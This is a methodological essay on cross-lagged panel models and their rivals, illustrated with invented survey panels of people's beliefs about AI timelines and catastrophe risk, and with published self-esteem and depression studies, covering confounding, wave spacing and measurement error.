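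Defenders of the CLPM admit that it unrealistically implies that the correlation between people's earlier and later answers falls to zero in the long run. For the main personality traits, it levels off at around 0.4 to 0.5. They reply that the RI-CLPM errs in the opposite direction by treating part of each answer as perfectly stable. People's positions relative to one another do change over several years, and the RI-CLPM counts some of that slow change as departures from each person's stable level, so those departures are no longer purely within-person.

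Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2022), in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects*, approach the question through causal inference. Researchers can measure and adjust for characteristics that might influence both variables, which in an AI survey might include occupation, technical background and general pessimism. Or they can use a random intercept to represent whatever is stable about each person. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* argues that adjusting for measured characteristics is often reasonable and that a general rule favouring random intercepts is premature. Usami adds that Lüdtke and Robitzsch see a use for CLPMs that include answers from two or more waves back, because these better indicate where a person usually stands.

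### What the critics reply

Lucas argues in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* that these defences overlook well-known limitations of the CLPM. An interest in differences between people doesn't justify a model that mixes them with changes within people. In the invented panel where nobody infers either belief from the other, the CLPM gives cross-lagged effects of 0.25 in both directions. A defender could call this a prospective effect of differences between people. It is correct as a prediction, but nobody's timeline caused their risk estimate to rise. The CLPM is therefore much more useful for forecasting which respondents will be most worried next year than for explaining why they will be worried.

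Adding earlier answers to the equation reduces the false effect only slowly. With one more wave, the false effect in that panel splits into 0.12 for the latest wave and 0.12 for the one before, so the total hardly falls. With ten earlier waves, the total is still about 0.11.

The problem also occurs in real data. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested the model on randomly selected pairs of variables with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70 from a large longitudinal study, and almost always found evidence of a causal effect. The correlation between dates and risk among the AI safety leaders was 0.25 in size, within that range. A positive CLPM result for these two beliefs would therefore be weak evidence of inference, because researchers should expect one from almost any two variables with a similar correlation.

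The CLPM can also misidentify which belief drives the other. In the regulation example based on Cao, the only effect between the two beliefs is that of risk estimates on timelines, yet the CLPM estimates a larger effect in the other direction.

Hamaker thinks the argument has focused too narrowly on the choice of model, and wants researchers to be more explicit about their question and the timescale of the process. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) recommend defining the quantity of interest first, then choosing the study design and analysis to fit it. For belief-to-belief inference, that quantity is how much a person's risk estimate would change if their own timeline changed. Orth and colleagues themselves recommend the RI-CLPM for questions about change within a person. Both camps' advice therefore supports using the RI-CLPM here, although it would still miss a case like Lena's.

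### Old inferences look like traits

The defenders' complaint about lasting effects matters most for inferences that people drew before the panel began. Suppose that in 2018 Karim read and believed a forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2032. Over the next few months he worked out how little time this left for safety research and settled on a 30% risk of catastrophe. He has given roughly the same date and risk ever since.

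Karim gives an early date and a high risk estimate at every wave of a panel that starts in 2024. Neither belief departs much from its usual level, so his answers contribute almost nothing to the lagged effects, but they add a lot to the correlation between the random intercepts because he is far from the average on both beliefs. His answers would look the same if a gloomy temperament had produced both beliefs.

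The same is true of a whole population. Suppose nobody has a disposition that affects their beliefs about AI. Years ago, everyone adopted the timeline of whichever forecaster they happened to read first. Each person then based a risk estimate on that timeline and some considerations of their own, so settled timelines and risk estimates correlate at 0.8. When the panel begins, these settled beliefs account for 60% of the variation in people's answers, and passing influences account for the rest.

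The answers then have exactly the same correlations at every wave as in the earlier panel, where nobody had inferred one belief from the other. For both populations, the RI-CLPM estimates cross-lagged effects of zero and a correlation of 0.8 between the random intercepts. More respondents or more waves would not help to tell the two populations apart.

The CLPM does no better. It gives an effect of 0.25 in each direction for both populations, so its estimate from timelines to risk is not evidence of the old inference. The model gives the same effect from risk to timelines, an inference nobody drew, and it gives both effects in the population where nobody drew any inference.

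A strong correlation between random intercepts therefore means that something lasting links the two beliefs, but it doesn't show whether that is a disposition, an old inference, or a reading list that supplied both. If the cross-lagged effects are also near zero, that suggests people are not revising one belief in response to the other at a pace the panel can detect, but it is little evidence of how they arrived at their beliefs.

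The lasting link need not be permanent either. *Illusory traits* (Bailey, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) simulated systems in which many processes changed over time and no one had any fixed trait. When the analysis left out some of those processes, the RI-CLPM sometimes detected traits anyway. *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2024) followed up the finding.

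The RI-CLPM can represent slowly fading convictions as a stable trait. Suppose 60% of the variation in risk estimates comes from convictions that keep 95% of their strength from one wave to the next, and the other 40% comes from influences that last for one wave. Answers then correlate at 0.57 between neighbouring waves and at about 0.54 between waves 1 and 3. The RI-CLPM fits these correlations perfectly with a stable trait that accounts for 54% of the variation and a carry-over of 0.07. But none of the variation is permanent, and with waves six months apart, the convictions would lose half their strength in about seven years.

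In simulations by Bailey and colleagues, the RI-CLPM's lagged effects were less biased than the CLPM's even when the traits were illusory, and they do not conclude that researchers should drop the random intercept. An analyst of beliefs about AI can reasonably keep it to reduce bias in the lagged effects, without treating its variance as a measure of stable traits.

### Rival models

Other models also try to separate lasting differences from change, and each alters an assumption of the RI-CLPM. The stable trait, autoregressive trait and state (STARTS) model, which is older than the RI-CLPM, also includes a fixed trait and departures that may carry over, but it adds a state that affects only one occasion, such as a typing error. *Generating and Modeling CLPM/RI-CLPM/STARTS Data*, an online simulator, shows that setting the state variance to zero turns STARTS into the RI-CLPM, and setting the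 trait variance to zero as well gives the CLPM.

STARTS is more realistic than the RI-CLPM for answers that people give hastily, but its estimates are much less precise. Orth and colleagues cite a simulation study in which the RI-CLPM's standard errors were 1.3 to 2.6 times as large as the CLPM's, and those of STARTS were 3.3 to 38.7 times as large as the CLPM's. Researchers using STARTS also usually assume that the amount of variation stays constant over time, which would be doubtful if opinion about AI were polarising.

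The latent curve model with structured residuals (LCM-SR) replaces each person's fixed level with a personal trend, usually a straight line, and estimates lagged effects on departures from that trend. It needs at least four waves. Suppose Maya's AI timeline estimate moves from 2045 to 2041, 2037 and 2033 over four waves, while her risk estimate rises from 10% to 15%, 20% and 25%. If the group's averages stay the same, the RI-CLPM treats these changes as departures from her fixed levels, which can contribute to a cross-lagged effect. The LCM-SR assigns all of the changes to her two trends, leaving no departures to contribute to a lagged effect. Usami compares this to "throwing the baby out with the bathwater", since steady change may be what a researcher wants to explain. Removing the trend makes sense if it comes from something irrelevant to the question, but steady revision may well be how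 people work out what shorter timelines imply.

The dynamic panel model, which economists use widely, puts the stable difference inside the lagged equation:

> Risk now = constant + personal push + *c* × soonness before + *d* × risk before + residual

Each person gets the same push at every wave, but its effects build up. If the push adds 2 percentage points each time and half of any increase carries over to the next wave, it contributes 2 points at the first wave, 3 at the second and 3.5 at the third, and approaches 4. A push towards short timelines also affects risk estimates through *c*. This could describe newcomers who are still moving towards a settled view well, because the model allows the push to correlate with people's first answers. Usami doubts that such a simple formula captures the real influences on people, and points out that a factor whose contribution changes over time is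 no longer a stable trait.

The choice between the dynamic panel model and the RI-CLPM matters less for people who settled their views long ago. For them, the accumulated effect of stable differences has stopped growing, so it behaves like a random intercept. If the lagged effects are also constant over time, both models give the same values for them. Neither model can recover Karim's inference from 2018.

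Fixed-effects regression subtracts each person's own average from their answers and analyses what remains. It needs no assumption about how stable differences are distributed or whether they are related to the other variables. In its usual form it relates answers from the same wave, so it can show that people are more worried in waves when they give earlier dates, but not which belief changed first.

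Adding the previous wave's answers to the regression would address the order of changes, but it biases the estimates in short panels. Each person's average contains the chance influences from every wave, so subtracting it spreads those influences across all the scores. In the three-wave example where timelines have a true effect of 0.30 on risk estimates and departures from a person's average don't carry over, the regression estimates an effect of 0.23 and a carry-over of −0.47. The bias shrinks with more waves. In a short panel, analysts can avoid it by fitting the dynamic panel model with maximum likelihood.

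### Seven models on the same data

Orth and colleagues compared seven models on a long-standing question about self-esteem and depression. One theory holds that low self-esteem makes people vulnerable to depression, and another that depression lastingly lowers self-esteem. They used ten samples of 326 to 8,259 people from six longitudinal studies, with at least four equally spaced waves. They chose real data because simulated data would favour whichever model had generated them.

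The CLPM and the RI-CLPM gave usable solutions in every sample. The other five were STARTS, the LCM-SR and three further models that combine personal growth curves with lagged effects, and these often failed. Even after the researchers held the residual variances and covariances constant over time, four of the five had problems in 40% to 70% of the samples. That left two models to compare properly. These are their average standardised effects, where a negative number means that lower self-esteem goes with more depression:

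| Effect | CLPM | RI-CLPM |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem on later depression | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Depression on later self-esteem | −0.06 | −0.04 |

Someone who saw only the CLPM results would conclude that low self-esteem contributes to depression, and that this effect is about twice as large as the reverse one. In the RI-CLPM, both effects are small and about equal, and the effect of self-esteem falls just short of statistical significance. The effects have the same signs in both models, but the main support for the vulnerability theory almost disappears in the RI-CLPM.

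The RI-CLPM fitted the data better, but Orth and colleagues think the research question should decide between the models. They also count the consistency of the CLPM's cross-lagged effects as a point in its favour, since these varied no more between samples than chance would predict. This is weak support because a false effect can be just as consistent. For example, every large sample from the invented panel would give the same false effect of 0.25.

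The greater variation in the RI-CLPM's estimates was probably mostly due to imprecision rather than real differences between the samples. Orth and colleagues checked this by looking at the uncertainty within each sample, where the RI-CLPM's confidence intervals were also nearly twice as wide as the CLPM's.

In another study of the same question, *The Longitudinal Association Between Self-esteem and Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents*, Masselink, Van Roekel and colleagues (2018) fitted both models to three waves of data from samples of 1,948, 1,455 and 316 young people. The models disagreed less here, giving effects of similar size. The RI-CLPM supported a small effect of self-esteem on later depressive symptoms and no effect in the other direction. Removing stable differences therefore does not always make an effect vanish, and we can't use the results of Orth and colleagues to guess what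 would happen with beliefs about AI.

The RI-CLPM's 95% confidence intervals for the effect of self-esteem were 0.23 wide on average, so a typical sample could not have distinguished an effect of 0.10 from zero. A panel of a hundred AI experts would be less than a third the size of the smallest sample, so its estimates would probably be even less precise. Orth and colleagues recommend that researchers choose and register their model before they see the results. This is particularly good advice for a panel on AI beliefs, since an analyst who tried both models on a small sample could probably find support for either explanation.

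## When does a lagged effect mean that one belief changed another?

Suppose a panel of AI experts is large enough for the RI-CLPM to work well, and the model gives a clearly positive cross-lagged effect from soonness to risk. This shows that changes in the experts' timelines came before changes in their risk estimates, but it doesn't show that the first caused the second.

Take Priya, who moves her date from 2045 to 2032 at wave 2 and raises her risk estimate from 15% to 20% at wave 3. The effect of the new date is the difference between 20% and the estimate she would have given at wave 3 if her date had stayed at 2045. Nobody can observe that second number. Researchers can only estimate an average effect, by comparing people whose dates moved with people whose dates didn't. The comparison is fair only if:

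- nothing that the model leaves out affects both soonness at one wave and risk at the next
- whatever is stable about a person shifts their answers by the same amount at every wave
- a change in one belief doesn't affect the other within the same wave
- the gap between waves suits the speed at which people draw the inference.

Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, add that the cause may be poorly defined. People can lose weight by dieting, exercising or having a limb amputated, and each affects lifespan differently. Similarly, an expert might bring her date forward because a new training method works, or because two governments have started racing each other. The second reason would probably raise her risk estimate more. A cross-lagged effect averages over whatever reasons people had during the panel.

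### News that moves one belief before the other

A random intercept removes influences that stay the same over time. *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) notes that panel models remain vulnerable to influences that change, such as sudden events and shifts in the information people receive. Yu and Finkel (2026) give the same warning about fixed-effects regression. For this reason, *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* concludes that the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model (RI-CLPM) does not allow strong causal inference.

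Rohrer and Murayama give the example of a party that makes someone talkative right away and happier for several days. Her talkativeness today then predicts her happiness tomorrow, even after researchers control for her happiness today, because the party caused both. The release of a new AI system could work the same way. People who try it may move their forecast dates earlier that week, but raise their risk estimates only months later, after reading about its failures and misuse.

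If a release moved everybody equally, the wave mean would absorb the change. But a release that reaches only some respondents can produce a misleading lagged effect. Suppose a new system comes out before every wave and a random half of the respondents try it. At the next survey, they give dates four years earlier than they otherwise would, and at the survey after that, they give risk estimates three points higher. Both changes last for one wave, and nobody infers one belief from the other.

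Dates in the two halves then lie 2 years either side of the average, and later risk estimates lie 1.5 points either side, so the covariance is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If other passing influences add as much variation to people's dates as the new systems do, the variance of the date departures is 4 + 4 = 8. The RI-CLPM estimates *c* at 3 ÷ 8, or about 0.38 points of risk for each year earlier that a person's date falls, and *b* at zero. The pattern would be the same if people inferred risk from their timelines.

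Checking the model's fit doesn't reveal the hidden influence in this example, because the model reproduces every variance and covariance exactly. *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* proposes a diagnostic for hidden influences, but no test based on variances and covariances could detect this one.

Researchers can do better by asking about the news directly. Mund, Johnson and Nestler (2021), in *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models*, discuss the effect of adding measured influences that vary over time. In the example, if respondents reported accurately whether they had tried each new system, adding their answers to the equation would remove the false effect of 0.38. But if one in ten answered wrongly, about 0.20 would remain. A real survey would also have to ask about everything else that might have changed experts' minds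 in the past six months, which is hardly possible.

### People who react more strongly to news

Even when everyone sees the same news at the same time, some people react more strongly than others. Someone who pictures AI as a new kind of agent may treat each impressive release as a large step towards human-level AI, while someone who pictures a piece of software may shrug. This is a disposition, but it affects how far people move rather than where they usually stand:

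> Soonness = wave mean + random intercept + sensitivity × shock + other influences

Each person's sensitivity stays the same throughout the panel. The shock, which is the size of the news before a given wave, is the same for everybody. Their product differs both between people and between waves, so the wave mean and the random intercept can't absorb all of it.

Suppose a panel has equal numbers of people like Nora, who brings her date forward by two years for each unit of news, and people like Omar, who ignores the news. Each reaction fades before the next wave:

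| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shock | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Nora's reaction (years earlier) | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Omar's reaction (years earlier) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group average | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Nora's distance from the group | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Her average distance over three waves | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **What remains as a departure** | **−1** | **2** | **−1** |

The remainder is generally the person's sensitivity minus the average sensitivity, multiplied by the shock minus the average shock. It is zero only if everyone reacts equally or the shock is the same size at every wave.

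Now suppose the same sensitivity also determines how much people's risk estimates react. The months before wave 1 are quiet, and equally surprising releases come before waves 2 and 3. Reactions to these releases account for half the variation in people's departures at those two waves, and the other half is unrelated between beliefs and between waves. Nobody infers one belief from the other. An RI-CLPM that lets effects differ between waves gives no cross-lagged effects from wave 1 to wave 2, but effects of 0.33 in both directions from wave 2 to wave 3. People who react most to the first release also react most to the second, so an unusually early date at wave 2 predicts an unusually high risk estimate at wave 3.

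An analyst could easily conclude that people had learned from the releases to connect timelines with danger. If the second release had disappointed people as much as the first impressed them, both effects would be −0.33. If there had been only one release, and it had moved dates before wave 2 and risk estimates before wave 3, the model would give an effect of 0.5 from soonness to risk and none in the other direction.

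This matters a lot for deciding whether a disposition or inference explains a lagged effect, because a disposition alone gives cross-lagged effects near zero only if it shifts each person's answers by the same amount at every wave. Rohrer and Murayama note the same limit for fixed-effects regression and the dynamic panel model, which remove stable influences only if the effects of those influences don't change over time. Analysts could let the random intercept carry a different weight at each wave, but that would absorb the reactions only if people's sensitivity were exactly proportional to how far their usual answer lies from the average.

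### Inferences that take days

When people revise their risk estimates within days of adopting a new expected date, the cross-lagged effect depends mainly on how long they keep expecting that date. Suppose that expecting the date one year sooner raises a person's risk estimate by 0.4 points almost immediately and has no slower effect. If a tenth of any departure from the person's usual date carries over to the next wave, the RI-CLPM gives a cross-lagged effect of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If eight-tenths carries over, it gives 0.32. A researcher could therefore mistake the same quick inference for almost no inference or for a strong, slow one.

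Muthén and Asparouhov (2024), in *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, study models that also allow effects within a wave:

> Risk departure now = *g* × soonness departure now + *c* × soonness departure before + *d* × risk departure before + residual

> Soonness departure now = *h* × risk departure now + *a* × soonness departure before + *b* × risk departure before + residual

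Two beliefs have only one correlation within a wave, which can't determine both *g* and *h*. The researcher has to get the missing information from an assumption, and different models make different ones:

| Model | Effects between beliefs | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| RI-CLPM | Lagged, in both directions | No effects within a wave |
| Same-wave effects only | Same-wave, in both directions | No lagged effects between the beliefs |
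| Same-wave and lagged effects | Both kinds, in both directions | Constant same-wave effects, and no outside influence on both beliefs within a wave |
| One-way same-wave effect | Lagged in both directions, same-wave in one | The researcher chose the right direction, and no outside influence affects both beliefs within a wave |

With three waves, these models have the same number of unknowns and fit any data equally well, so researchers can't tell from the data which is right and have to judge the models by their assumptions. The assumption that there are no outside influences is a poor one for beliefs about AI. A model with that assumption would avoid mistaking quick inferences for slow ones, but if a widely reported accident changed people's dates and risk estimates in the same month, it would treat the shared change as one belief influencing the other.

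Muthén and Asparouhov also describe a model that allows outside influences within a wave but holds both the same-wave and the lagged effects constant over time. It can estimate *g* only if the carry-over of people's departures changes over time. Suppose half of any departure in dates carries over between waves 1 and 2, and the RI-CLPM gives a cross-lagged effect of 0.25 from soonness to risk. Between waves 2 and 3, the carry-over is 0.30 and the cross-lagged effect is 0.17. The cross-lagged effect fell by 0.08 while the carry-over fell by 0.20, so *g* is 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 0.4. The true lagged effect is therefore 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05.

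If carry-over had stayed the same, the calculation would be zero divided by zero. If it had changed by only 0.02, an error of 0.01 in one cross-lagged effect would shift *g* by 0.5. This model failed on three of the five real data sets that Muthén and Asparouhov tried and needed special care on the other two.

The version without outside influences worked on all five, but it needs a lot of data. In simulated panels of 500 people and three waves, it detected a medium-sized same-wave effect only 58% of the time by the more conservative of two tests. A one-way model can also fit the data well when its direction is wrong. Muthén and Asparouhov simulated data in which self-esteem affected depression within a wave but depression did not affect self-esteem. A model with only the reverse same-wave effect fitted equally well and gave estimates between −0.39 and −0.67 for an effect that was actually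 zero.

One of the real data sets followed 663 adults over five waves, two months apart. In the RI-CLPM, the only cross-lagged effect was that depression slightly lowered later self-esteem. The model with both lagged and same-wave effects also showed this, with a standardised effect of about −0.1, but it showed a much larger same-wave effect of self-esteem on depression, about −0.4. In three of the other data sets, an effect that looked lagged in the RI-CLPM became a same-wave effect in the model that allowed both. The two models had similar fit throughout.

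Muthén and Asparouhov conclude that researchers can't rely on the RI-CLPM to establish lagged effects, though the data often provide better evidence for an effect's direction than for its timing. They recommend reporting several models side by side. Speyer, Zhu and colleagues make a similar case in *On the importance of considering concurrent effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel modelling*, using data on bullying and emotional problems. For AI beliefs, direction matters more than timing, because inferring one belief from another counts as an effect whether it takes a week or six months. But news that affects both beliefs could account for evidence in either direction.

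Researchers can also use an instrument, which is something that changes one belief and can affect the other only through it. *Using Instrumental Variables to Measure Causation over Time in Cross-Lagged Panel Models* (Singh, Verhulst and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding instruments lets researchers estimate lagged and same-wave effects together from two waves. *umx version 4.5* (2025) describes software that offers an RI-CLPM with instruments. A natural instrument for AI timelines is hard to think of, because almost any information about how fast AI is progressing is also information about how dangerous it is. Randomly assigned information is more promising.

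### How the gap between waves changes the effect

Suppose that 0.7 of any departure in either belief carries over from one month to the next, and that soonness has a standardised effect of 0.10 on risk a month later, with no effect in the other direction. Panels with different gaps would find:

| Gap between waves | Carry-over | Effect of soonness on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.70 | 0.10 |
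| 3 months | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 6 months | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 9 months | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 12 months | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Over three months, soonness can influence risk in the first, second or third month, and the departure has to carry over for the other two. The effect is therefore 3 × 0.7² × 0.10, or about 0.15. Over nine months, soonness can influence risk in any of the nine, and the departure has to carry over for the other eight, so the effect is 9 × 0.7⁸ × 0.10, or about 0.05. Two research teams could study the same experts and correctly find effects of 0.15 and 0.05 because one surveyed them every three months and the other every nine.

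Continuous-time models replace the steps from wave to wave with an equation for how fast each belief is changing at any moment. In the example, with time in months, it would be:

> Rate of change in risk = 0.143 × soonness − 0.357 × risk + random influences

The effect of soonness on risk after *t* months is then 0.143 × *t* × 0.7ᵗ, which gives every value in the last column of the table. Analysts can use panels with unequal gaps, convert results from different panels to the same interval, and estimate when an effect peaks. Here the peak comes just before three months.

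*Drawing Conclusions from Cross-Lagged Relationships* shows when the gap between waves could change a study's conclusion as well as the size of the estimated effects. If only two variables influence each other, and their departures fade smoothly without swinging back and forth, the gap can't reverse the sign of an effect or change which effect is larger, because both effects grow and shrink by the same factor. With three or more variables, the gap could do either.

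Suppose the monthly example also includes people's expectations of regulation. In this version, soonness raises expected regulation by 0.2 a month later, expected regulation lowers risk estimates by 0.2 a month after that, and 0.7 of any departure in expected regulation also carries over each month. The effect of soonness on risk is still 0.10 after one month, but falls to 0.06 after three and −0.04 after six. A monthly panel would therefore suggest that short timelines make people more worried, while a panel surveyed every six months would suggest that they make people less worried.

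Continuous-time models can't recover information that a slow panel didn't record. With nine months between waves, only 0.04 of a departure carries over, and a small panel would often estimate this as negative by chance. A model in which departures fade smoothly can't produce a negative carry-over. Even a positive estimate might be 0.02 or 0.10, which, with the same nine-month effect of 0.05, would imply monthly effects of about 0.19 and 0.04 respectively. Dormann and Griffin (2015), who study the best interval for a panel, assume that influence is continuous and name many waves at very short intervals as the only alternative. But asking experts every month whether they have changed their minds could teach them to connect the two questions. Beliefs about AI may also jump on the day of a release, which fits poorly with a steady rate of influence.

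### Adjusting for influences that change

Measured influences on beliefs are also hard to adjust for when the beliefs affect them. Suppose expecting AI sooner leads people to read more about it, and the reading later leads them to give earlier dates and higher risk estimates. If analysts ignore reading, it remains a common cause of both beliefs. If they simply hold it constant, they remove the part of the initial change's effect that worked through reading.

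Epidemiologists have developed methods for this situation, and Usami (2022), in *Within-Person Variability Score-Based Causal Inference*, combines them with the random intercept. The first step estimates each person's departures at each wave, using weights that preserve the correlations between variables. The second step estimates causal effects from those scores in one of two ways:

- Marginal structural models give more weight to people whose dates were unexpected given their past beliefs and reading. In the weighted sample, dates no longer depend on that past, so researchers can compare people with early and late dates without holding reading constant.
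- Structural nested mean models look for the effect size that, once subtracted from later risk estimates, leaves them unrelated to dates among people with the same past. Usami prefers these because the estimate can still be right if the analyst has correctly modelled how reading relates to either dates or risk, but not both.

Unlike the RI-CLPM, the second step doesn't assume that measured influences have linear effects. This would suit studies of reading about AI, where the first few articles probably change someone's mind more than the fiftieth. The method can also estimate the joint effect of several changes, such as giving an unusually early date at two waves in a row. In Usami's simulations, it estimated the true effects well, while methods that ignored stable traits could be severely biased.

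The method corrects only for influences that the survey measured, so it would correct for shared news only as well as the survey's questions measured it. The scores from the first step would still contain Nora's reactions, because that step removes only a constant level. Usami argues that the stable traits in the RI-CLPM are random intercepts, not unmeasured common causes of the variables. Removing them therefore does not control for everything that is stable about a person.

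### Which belief leads?

When the RI-CLPM gives effects in both directions, researchers often ask which is larger. *How to Evaluate Causal Dominance Hypotheses in Lagged Effects Models* (2023) calls a variable "causally dominant" if it has the stronger standardised effect on the other, and proposes a statistical criterion for comparing the two effects, which performed adequately in simulations. Comparing the effects directly is better than noting that one is statistically significant and the other isn't. But the criterion only shows which coefficient is larger. In the news example, *c* was positive and *b* was zero even though neither belief influenced the other.

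Standardising can mislead even when both effects are causal, because standardised effects depend on how much each belief varies. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 5 years and 4 points, an effect of 0.2 points of risk for each year sooner became 0.25 when standardised. If each point of risk also brought later dates forward by 0.2 years, that effect would be 0.16 when standardised. With standard deviations of 4 years and 5 points, the two results would swap. Researchers might therefore conclude that timelines lead if a year of impressive releases had widened the spread of timelines, or that risk estimates lead if a year of accidents had widened the spread of risk estimates, even though people reasoned in the same way in both years.

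The comparison also leaves out same-wave effects. For the 663 adults above, it would make depression appear to lead, while the model with both lagged and same-wave effects suggests that self-esteem had the stronger influence. If people quickly infer risk from timelines but take months to infer timelines from risk, risk could easily appear to lead in a six-monthly panel. Careless answers can also distort the comparison, because they weaken the apparent effect of whichever belief people report less precisely. Experts may well report their timelines more precisely than their probabilities of catastrophe, and this alone could make timelines appear to lead.

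## How much of the recorded change is real?

All of these models start from the answers people give. Suppose Rosa puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% in one wave of a panel and at 20% in the next. She may have changed her mind, but other things could also have changed her answer, and a third wave would only partly reveal which:

| What happened between waves 1 and 2 | Rosa's likely answer at wave 3 |
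|---|---|
| Random error: she misread the question at wave 2. | About 10% |
| Temporary revision: an alarming article was still on her mind. | About 10% |
| Rounding: her belief rose from 14% to 16%, and she rounds to the nearest ten. | 10% or 20% |
| Changed wording: the researchers broadened their definition of "catastrophe". | About 20%, if they keep the new definition |
| Lasting revision: she learned something that changed her mind for good. | About 20% |

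When a respondent answers a question by mistake in one survey, it looks as if they briefly changed their mind. Rewording a question between surveys produces differences that look like a lasting change of mind. Unchanged answers can also mislead, because some people may repeat what they said last time to seem consistent.

Researchers can at least keep the wording the same. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers, each respondent randomly received one of two versions of the timeline questions. Some gave probabilities for fixed years, and others gave years for fixed probabilities. Respondents kept the same version throughout the survey, to reduce confusion. In a panel, they would also have to keep it across waves, or the analyst would mistake the effect of switching versions for a change of belief. Constant wording doesn't help if people can read a question in two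 ways, as they can with one about scenarios of AI progress in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. However, that panel has also repeated a question about AI's impact.

### Separating error from change

The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 how three waves can separate random error from real change. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in what people really believe; the rest is random error. Stability is the correlation between people's real beliefs at two different waves. With only two waves, a correlation of 0.65 between answers could mean that 35% of the variation is error and nobody's belief changed relative to anyone else's, or that there is no error and beliefs changed a lot.

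Error weakens the correlation between any two waves by the same factor, however far apart they are. Real change accumulates, so it weakens the correlation between waves 1 and 3 more than the correlation between neighbouring waves. In Heise's model:

> Correlation between waves 1 and 2 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2
>
> Correlation between waves 2 and 3 = reliability × stability from 2 to 3
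>
> Correlation between waves 1 and 3 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2 × stability from 2 to 3

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability. Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, works through an example in which the correlations are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.60:

> Reliability = 0.65 × 0.65 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70
>
> Stability between neighbouring waves = 0.60 ÷ 0.65 = 0.92

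If these were estimates of AI risk, most of the recorded change would be error. When answers have a variance of 1, the change between consecutive waves has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.65) = 0.70. Real change accounts for 2 × 0.70 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.11 of that, or about 15%.

Fitting a random intercept to the same three correlations gives a very different picture. The correlation with wave 1 falls by 0.35 and then by 0.05, so the carry-over is 0.05 ÷ 0.35 = 0.14:

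| | Heise's model | Random intercept, no error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed personal level | None | 59% of the variation |
| Beliefs that change | 70%, with a carry-over of 0.92 | 41%, with a carry-over of 0.14 |
| Random error | 30% | None |
| Share of recorded change that is real | About 15% | All of it |

Both models reproduce the correlations exactly, so we can't tell from the data which is right. A fourth wave could help distinguish them, because Heise's model predicts a correlation of 0.55 between waves 1 and 4, while the random-intercept model predicts 0.59. But a panel of 100 people would be too small to detect that difference reliably.

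Heise's formulas assume that past beliefs affect the present only through the previous wave. Long warns that when this is false, as it would be if people had fixed dispositions, the formulas understate reliability and overstate stability. If the reliability in the example were really 0.90, the stability would be 0.65 ÷ 0.90, or only 0.72. Long suggests checking the assumption by testing whether wave 1 helps to predict wave 3 once wave 2 is held constant. This check is of limited use because wave 1 can help to predict wave 3 even when Heise's assumptions hold exactly. In that case, the correlations in the example still give wave 1 a coefficient of 0.31, because a second imperfect answer helps to show what the person really believed.

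The estimates can also be very imprecise. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, which studies this kind of model, shows that reliability estimates can vary widely between samples, especially when beliefs are unstable. It also shows that small departures from the model's assumptions about how beliefs change can badly bias the estimates. With 100 respondents, the correlation of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.06. If it were one standard error higher, at 0.66, the formula would give an impossible stability of 1.02.

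### What error does to the RI-CLPM

The RI-CLPM treats measurement error as part of people's departures from their usual level, and error can make up a large part of those departures even when the answers are fairly reliable. Suppose 60% of the variation in soonness comes from stable levels, 20% from real departures and 20% from error. The answers are 80% reliable, but the model separates out the stable 60%, and half of what remains is error. If the true effect of soonness on later risk estimates is 0.30 and departures don't carry over from one wave to the next, the RI-CLPM estimates the effect at 0.15.

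Random error in people's answers can also make one belief appear to affect the other. Suppose the news moves both beliefs, so that real departures in dates and risk estimates correlate at 0.5, and half of any departure carries over to the next wave. Nobody infers either belief from the other. Real departures have a standard deviation of 4 years for dates and 4 percentage points for risk. People report their dates exactly, but their risk answers also contain random error with a standard deviation of 4 points.

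The RI-CLPM fits these data perfectly but gives a false effect, in which each year earlier that people put the date raises their next risk estimate by 0.18 points. It finds no effect in the other direction. It also puts the carry-over of risk estimates from one wave to the next at 0.14 instead of 0.50. The false effect appears because people's risk answers measure their beliefs about risk imprecisely, so the dates they gave in the same wave add information about those beliefs. If the error were in the dates instead, the false effect would run from risk to dates. So the belief that people report more precisely can appear to influence the other even when there is no effect in either direction.

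### Round numbers and small probabilities

People who are asked for a probability usually give a round number, such as 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50%. Some who answer 50% mean an even chance, and others probably mean they have no idea. Rounding exaggerates some changes, like Rosa's, and hides others. Samir, who also rounds to the nearest ten, could double his estimate from 6% to 12% and answer 10% both times.

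Heise's method doesn't handle rounding well, because it assumes that errors are random, while someone whose belief stays at 14% makes the same rounding error at every wave. Long cites evidence that ordinary correlations understate reliability by about 0.1 on scales with fewer than about 16 options. Respondents who use only round numbers turn a percentage scale into one with perhaps a dozen options, so correlations may also understate the reliability of risk estimates.

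A further problem is how to measure the size of a change. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. A move from 0.1% to 1% and a move from 50% to 51% are almost the same in percentage points, but not in log-odds:

> From 0.1% to 1%: ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) − ln(0.001 ÷ 0.999) = −4.60 + 6.91 = 2.31
>
> From 50% to 51%: ln(0.51 ÷ 0.49) − ln(0.50 ÷ 0.50) = 0.04 − 0 = 0.04

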